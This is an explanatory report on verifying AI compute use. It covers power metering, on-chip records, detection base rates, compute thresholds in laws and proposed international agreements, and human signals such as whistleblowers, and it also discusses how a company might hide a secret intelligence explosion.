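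The monitor learns from recordings of permitted work, so its accuracy depends on what those recordings contain. When Kimpson left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That mistake is easy to notice, but if training gets into the recordings, the monitor can miss later training while seeming to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the operator makes the recordings, and would have to test the monitor periodically with known training work. They would also need recordings from several days, because a separate check that used a reference recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of answer generation on other days.

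A company with many models and constantly changing demand would have to declare and record far more than one small model doing three things. Nobody has tested whether the method stays practical at that size. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared, so inspectors would have to find out what happened each time. Non-AI test programs, such as plain matrix multiplication, correctly set off the monitor almost continuously because they hadn't been declared.

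A classifier can instead learn to recognise training in general, but it may not work as well in another setting. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the same type of chip. One labelled all of the permitted prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The classifiers' 97% accuracy on unseen models doesn't guarantee the same accuracy with different software and workloads.

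### Can a meter show how much computing took place?

Many proposed rules limit the size of a training run, so inspectors would also want to know how many operations a site has performed. They can't determine this from the rhythm of its power use. If an agreement allowed runs below 10^25 FLOP, the tracker might detect a permitted run but couldn't distinguish it from a banned one.

Total energy seems more promising, because every operation uses some. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how far an inspector could get with it. The basic relation is:

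**energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead**

Energy use is hard to convert into a count of operations because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from how precisely the chip stored numbers, and the values of those numbers accounted for another factor of nearly two. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from about 2 × 10^17 to 5 × 10^18 operations.

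Inspectors can narrow the range if they know what precision the declared work used. Even then, they couldn't use the meter to rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured at the declared precision, and a chip works faster at lower precision. The 1.16 figure is a worst case that may not be achievable, but an experiment showed that at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity could be used for undeclared work without being noticed.

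With all the additional checks and assumptions combined, the worst case falls to 0.059. Inspectors would have to repeat the declared work on their own chips, know the clock speed of the monitored chips, and make assumptions about the kind of work that might be hidden. There is no reliable way yet to check the clock speed from outside. If inspectors don't know it, repeating the work hardly helps, and the worst case stays near the chip's full capacity.

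Even an uncertainty of 0.059, if it applied to 100,000 H100s, would amount to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP over ninety days, more than twice the estimate for training GPT-4. Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and don't claim that the result extends to whole sites, where shared cooling and power equipment would add further uncertainty.

### What each method asks of the operator

All of these methods require inspectors to know where the chips are, which is a separate problem. They also require different kinds of cooperation from the operator.

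| Method | What the operator has to accept | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Meter for the whole site | A sealed meter on the power cables that only inspectors control | A large job with a rhythm like training |
| Probes at the chips | Access to the servers, probably with inspectors on site | Whether a chip is training |
| Check against declared work | The same access, a full list of workloads and supervised recordings | Whether a chip is doing something undeclared |
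| On-chip records | Chips whose records the operator can't alter | Whether a chip is training, and potentially which code and data it used |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Inspectors' access to staff, and protection for those who report violations | Hidden sites or projects that staff know about |

The site meter is the least intrusive option, since it doesn't read any code, data or model parameters. But companies might still worry that it contained spying equipment, so both sides would have to examine the design. Probes are far more intrusive. A site with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes, unless inspectors checked a random sample or one probe could cover several chips, which nobody has tested.

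*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that on-chip records could reveal the most. The chips already produce the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, so collecting them costs almost nothing. But the operator controls the software that reports them and could send false ones. Preventing this would take more secure hardware, and the industry's record is poor. Intel reported that researchers in 2024 found 55 flaws in the features that it and its competitor AMD use to protect computations and verify hardware. Replacing chips that can't be made secure would also be expensive. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

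Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could start them sooner than technical methods. Whether they succeed depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the organisation. Staff can also explain what a run is for, which no meter can show. Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods because sensors and human sources have such different weaknesses. They think operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them.

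## What does hardware use reveal about who is working towards AGI?

Hardware use is a fairly good sign of who could train a leading model, but a much weaker sign of who is trying to build AGI. Even an accurate test can mislead inspectors when the activity they are looking for is rare, and some serious AGI work would need no unusual hardware.

### How much does an alarm tell inspectors?

Suppose an agreement requires operators to declare every large training run, and one site in 500 is hiding one. (This rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) Inspectors meter the power of every site, using a test that catches 96% of the hidden runs and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. Kimpson and colleagues got about these rates in simulated five-minute recordings when operators made no effort to hide. Among 500 sites, the test will probably flag the guilty one and about five innocent ones.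 A flagged site is therefore guilty only about one time in six:

**chance of guilt = (0.002 × 0.96) ÷ (0.002 × 0.96 + 0.998 × 0.01) = 16%**

Reducing false alarms would help far more than improving detection. After a full day of simulated observation, the test caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At those rates, 64% of flagged sites are in violation, even though the test misses more runs. That share also depends heavily on how common violations are.

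| Sites hiding a run | Chance of guilt (96% caught, 1% false alarms) | Chance of guilt (87% caught, 0.1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | 16% | 64% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 15% |

The 64% estimate is uncertain because Kimpson and colleagues counted only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. That count is consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%. The chance of guilt would be 78% at the lowest rate and 28% at the highest. Repeating the test might not clear an innocent site, because the same workload could trigger a false alarm every time.

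The test is still useful when a flagged site has a 16% chance of guilt, because inspectors can visit six sites instead of 500. If the test doesn't flag a site, the chance of guilt there falls from one in 500 to about one in 12,000. But this lower figure applies only to sites that inspectors know about and to runs large enough to affect the meter.

### Innocent sites that look suspicious

Different kinds of evidence produce different false alarms. Steady electricity demand can come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter, and a scientific simulation or a large batch of inference can produce a rhythm like that of training. A meter may also flag training that the agreement allows, such as fine-tuning or a run below the size limit.

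The false rhythm that power management can produce should matter less at large sites, because each chip has its own power management system and these systems aren't synchronised. Kimpson and colleagues' reasoning implies that, going from one chip to 10,000, the false rhythm grows about 100-fold while the rhythm of a synchronised training run grows 10,000-fold.

Cloud rental can lead inspectors to suspect the wrong organisation. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, for example, but the site serves OpenAI. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. These checks are easier for training than for inference, because a customer who rents a large cluster for months is hard to overlook. Inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many sent by other programs.

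Even when inspectors identify a training run and its owner, the run may have nothing to do with AGI. The owner could be building a video generator or a weather model.

### Work that hardware wouldn't reveal

Small research groups are the most obvious example of AGI work that hardware use can fail to reveal. Eight H100s were enough for about half of the inventions in Barnett's survey, and Byrnes thinks about ten could be enough for AGI. A group that rents its chips is even harder to detect because it has no data center of its own. To do 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, it would need about 320 H100s, or 0.3% of a site with 100,000.

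The most worrying work that hardware use fails to reveal may be inside a company whose data centres are already publicly known. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it somewhat unlikely but plausible that such a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly produce much better AI systems.

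A company working towards AGI might want secrecy because it fears that rivals would speed up, that spies would steal the model or that its government would step in. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would need to know about it. Hardware would give little warning, because the company would have built most of its data centres beforehand, and a data centre looks the same whether it runs research agents or chatbots. The whole process might take only a few months.

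Outsiders know how fast OpenAI's internal use of coding agents grew in 2026 only because OpenAI published the figure. A power meter wouldn't help much, because agents doing research run inference, just as models serving customers do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research.

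Outsiders might notice that a company had far more inference capacity than its public products needed. The essayist doubts this would work, because outsiders would have to know how much compute each model uses and how many people use it. Companies disclose little of this, and they have ordinary reasons to keep spare capacity.

There are good objections to the scenario. The writer guesses that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and investors usually want to see results before they provide that much, though the company could keep selling weaker models. A commenter doubts that progress would be sudden enough to leave outsiders behind, and adds that if only one or two companies could do this, governments would know which ones to watch. That seems right. Hardware evidence helps most by shortening the list of companies that need inspectors or auditors inside, though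 it can't show what a leading company is doing internally.

### What does finding nothing show?

If a state is rumoured to have a secret AI project and nobody has found a matching data centre, that is strong evidence against a project that would need a huge data centre, but almost no evidence against a small project.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that some government has a secret project, and a search then finds nothing. The table shows how far that estimate should fall. The detection chances are invented, but they follow the general pattern that satellites find large sites more easily.

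| What the project needs | H100s | Site power | Chance that a search would find it | Belief after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run like Grok 4's in ninety days | 161,000 | 210 MW | 90% | 1% |
| A run like GPT-4's in ninety days | 6,400 | 8 MW | 50% | 5% |
| A run like DeepSeek-V3's | 2,048 | 2.7 MW | 10% | 9% |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | 10 | 13 kW | 0% | 10% |

People who argue about such rumours may therefore be disagreeing about how much compute AGI needs. Someone who thinks a project must outspend the leading companies can reasonably dismiss a rumour when no site turns up, but someone who expects a new algorithm to run on ten chips can't. The government's aim also matters, since a project that copies published methods needs much less compute than one that tries to lead.

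The 90% in the first row may be too high for a government that is trying to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, other sensors would add only a little to a search. The distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the site, so there is little to intercept outside. Vibration and sound sensors could confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

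Failing to find secret facilities is also weak evidence that none exist unless the search was thorough, and Epoch AI's public database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they rarely publish what they find. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist today, but that this could change as governments come to see superintelligence as a military matter. A government could also run its project in a company's existing data centre instead of building a new one.

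### Laws that use compute as a proxy

Several governments already use training compute to decide which developers to regulate. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives reasons for this, including that compute can be measured and that governments can deny access to it. Lawmakers would rather regulate what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

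| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties, because the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | In force |
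| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties on safety plans and incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

By the estimates used earlier, Grok 4 is above all of these thresholds, while GPT-4 is above only the European one. DeepSeek-V3 is below them all, at about a third of the European threshold. Crossing the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is not very expensive. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, it costs about $14 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, not counting experiments.

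These laws regulate developers who come forward and are not designed to find hidden ones. They depend largely on companies' own records, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies don't always disclose or even track the exact compute they use. A developer that exceeded a threshold without reporting it would break the law, but no automatic system would alert regulators.

The American rules may soon change again. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on independent checks and emergency shutdowns (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published its recommendations for new legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). A December 2025 federal executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but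 Congress has passed no law that overrides them (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The leading bill to do so, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reports, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

### Limits proposed for international agreements

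Proposed international agreements go further and would ban some training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four that give numerical limits: MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table converts their limits on computing speed into numbers of H100s.

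| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Monitors or licenses runs above | Hardware rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Registration above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

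The hardware rules can matter more than the limits on total compute. The largest cluster allowed under *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years to reach the 10^27 limit at 40% utilisation, while the largest allowed under Aguirre's proposal would need less than ten months.

MIRI's draft sets the strictest limits because it aims to stop superintelligence, not just supervise it. Its ban would start slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high because, they say, nobody knows what scale is dangerous. They count 50 to 100 existing models that used more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so governments couldn't take them back, but the draft would ban any further training of them that uses more than 10^23 FLOP.

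The registration rule is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored site, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

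The draft also restricts research, because limits on chips don't stop people from finding better methods. The restrictions would cover more efficient training of general-purpose AI, decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and check that every training run above 10^22 FLOP used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in the training code would be evidence of banned research, even if that research had needed only a few chips.

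### Do compute thresholds go stale?

Critics say any fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk keeps changing.

A fixed hardware threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, because the same capability then takes less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in four years, the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. To keep covering the same capability, the 16-H100 rule would by then have to apply to roughly a single gaming card. Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer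 alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The other reason is that a model can do more if it uses more compute after training. Ansari finds that no existing threshold imposes any duty on inference. He suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. This hundredfold saving is illustrative, and Epoch AI roughly estimated that reasoning methods gave a tenfold saving in pretraining. Even a tenfold saving would bring a model from the American threshold down to the European one.

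Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points. Ansari thinks thresholds are still a useful first screen because they help regulators pick the few models to examine more closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, using tests of what models trained at each scale can do. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

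Adjusting the threshold works well for laws that regulate known companies. A regulator can lower the number or add a capability test, and the same companies will still be there to comply. It works much less well for a ban that has to catch secret projects, because each reduction extends the ban to smaller sites, which are harder to find. A limit of 10^24 FLOP already covers training runs on far fewer chips than satellites can detect. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are meant to keep the threshold from having to fall, but they would be harder to enforce than a rule about chips.

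Extending the rules to cover inference would not fully solve the problem either. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that large companies already use, but none would be adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself.

### Signs other than hardware

Most proposals for verifying international agreements also rely on people. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten examine, five would protect whistleblowers, four would use interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor where researchers work.

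Hiring is informative because few people know how to do frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. If several well-known specialists in large training runs joined an organisation with no public AI product, that would be stronger evidence of its aims than a purchase of chips, which have many uses. But AI companies hire such people all the time, so hiring is weak evidence of what one of them is doing in secret. Hiring will also become a weaker sign if AI systems take over more of the research.

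Orders for chips, cooling equipment and electrical transformers give earlier warning, since an organisation has to place them before it can use the equipment. But they mostly show capacity, and it is still uncertain who will use it and why. Small projects can rent or buy what they need without placing an unusual order.

Whistleblowers can provide the most direct evidence, but they need protection and proof. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The essay on secret intelligence explosions warns that people might dismiss a dramatic claim about a new model as hype. A commenter replied that internal papers or records of the model's work would be much more convincing, and the writer became somewhat more optimistic. Baker and colleagues also list national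 intelligence work as a source of evidence. A government can do this work without anyone's permission, but other countries would struggle to check the findings, so they may not settle a dispute.

A lack of publications can also be evidence of secret research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He correctly inferred that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on British work on a bomb the year before.

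The silence was informative because physicists had published freely on fission until shortly before. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so an outsider could infer almost nothing from one more unpublished result at OpenAI. An outsider could infer more if DeepSeek, which usually publishes its methods, suddenly stopped, or if a group of academics working on brain-like AI all stopped publishing at the same time. Even then, the academics might have taken jobs at a company that doesn't let them publish.

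These signs are most useful when combined with hardware evidence. For example, the flagged site had a 16% chance of guilt. If an employee then reports a hidden training run there, and such a report is ten times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one, the chance of guilt rises to about 66%. This holds only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A report from an employee who became suspicious because inspectors had flagged the site would add much less.
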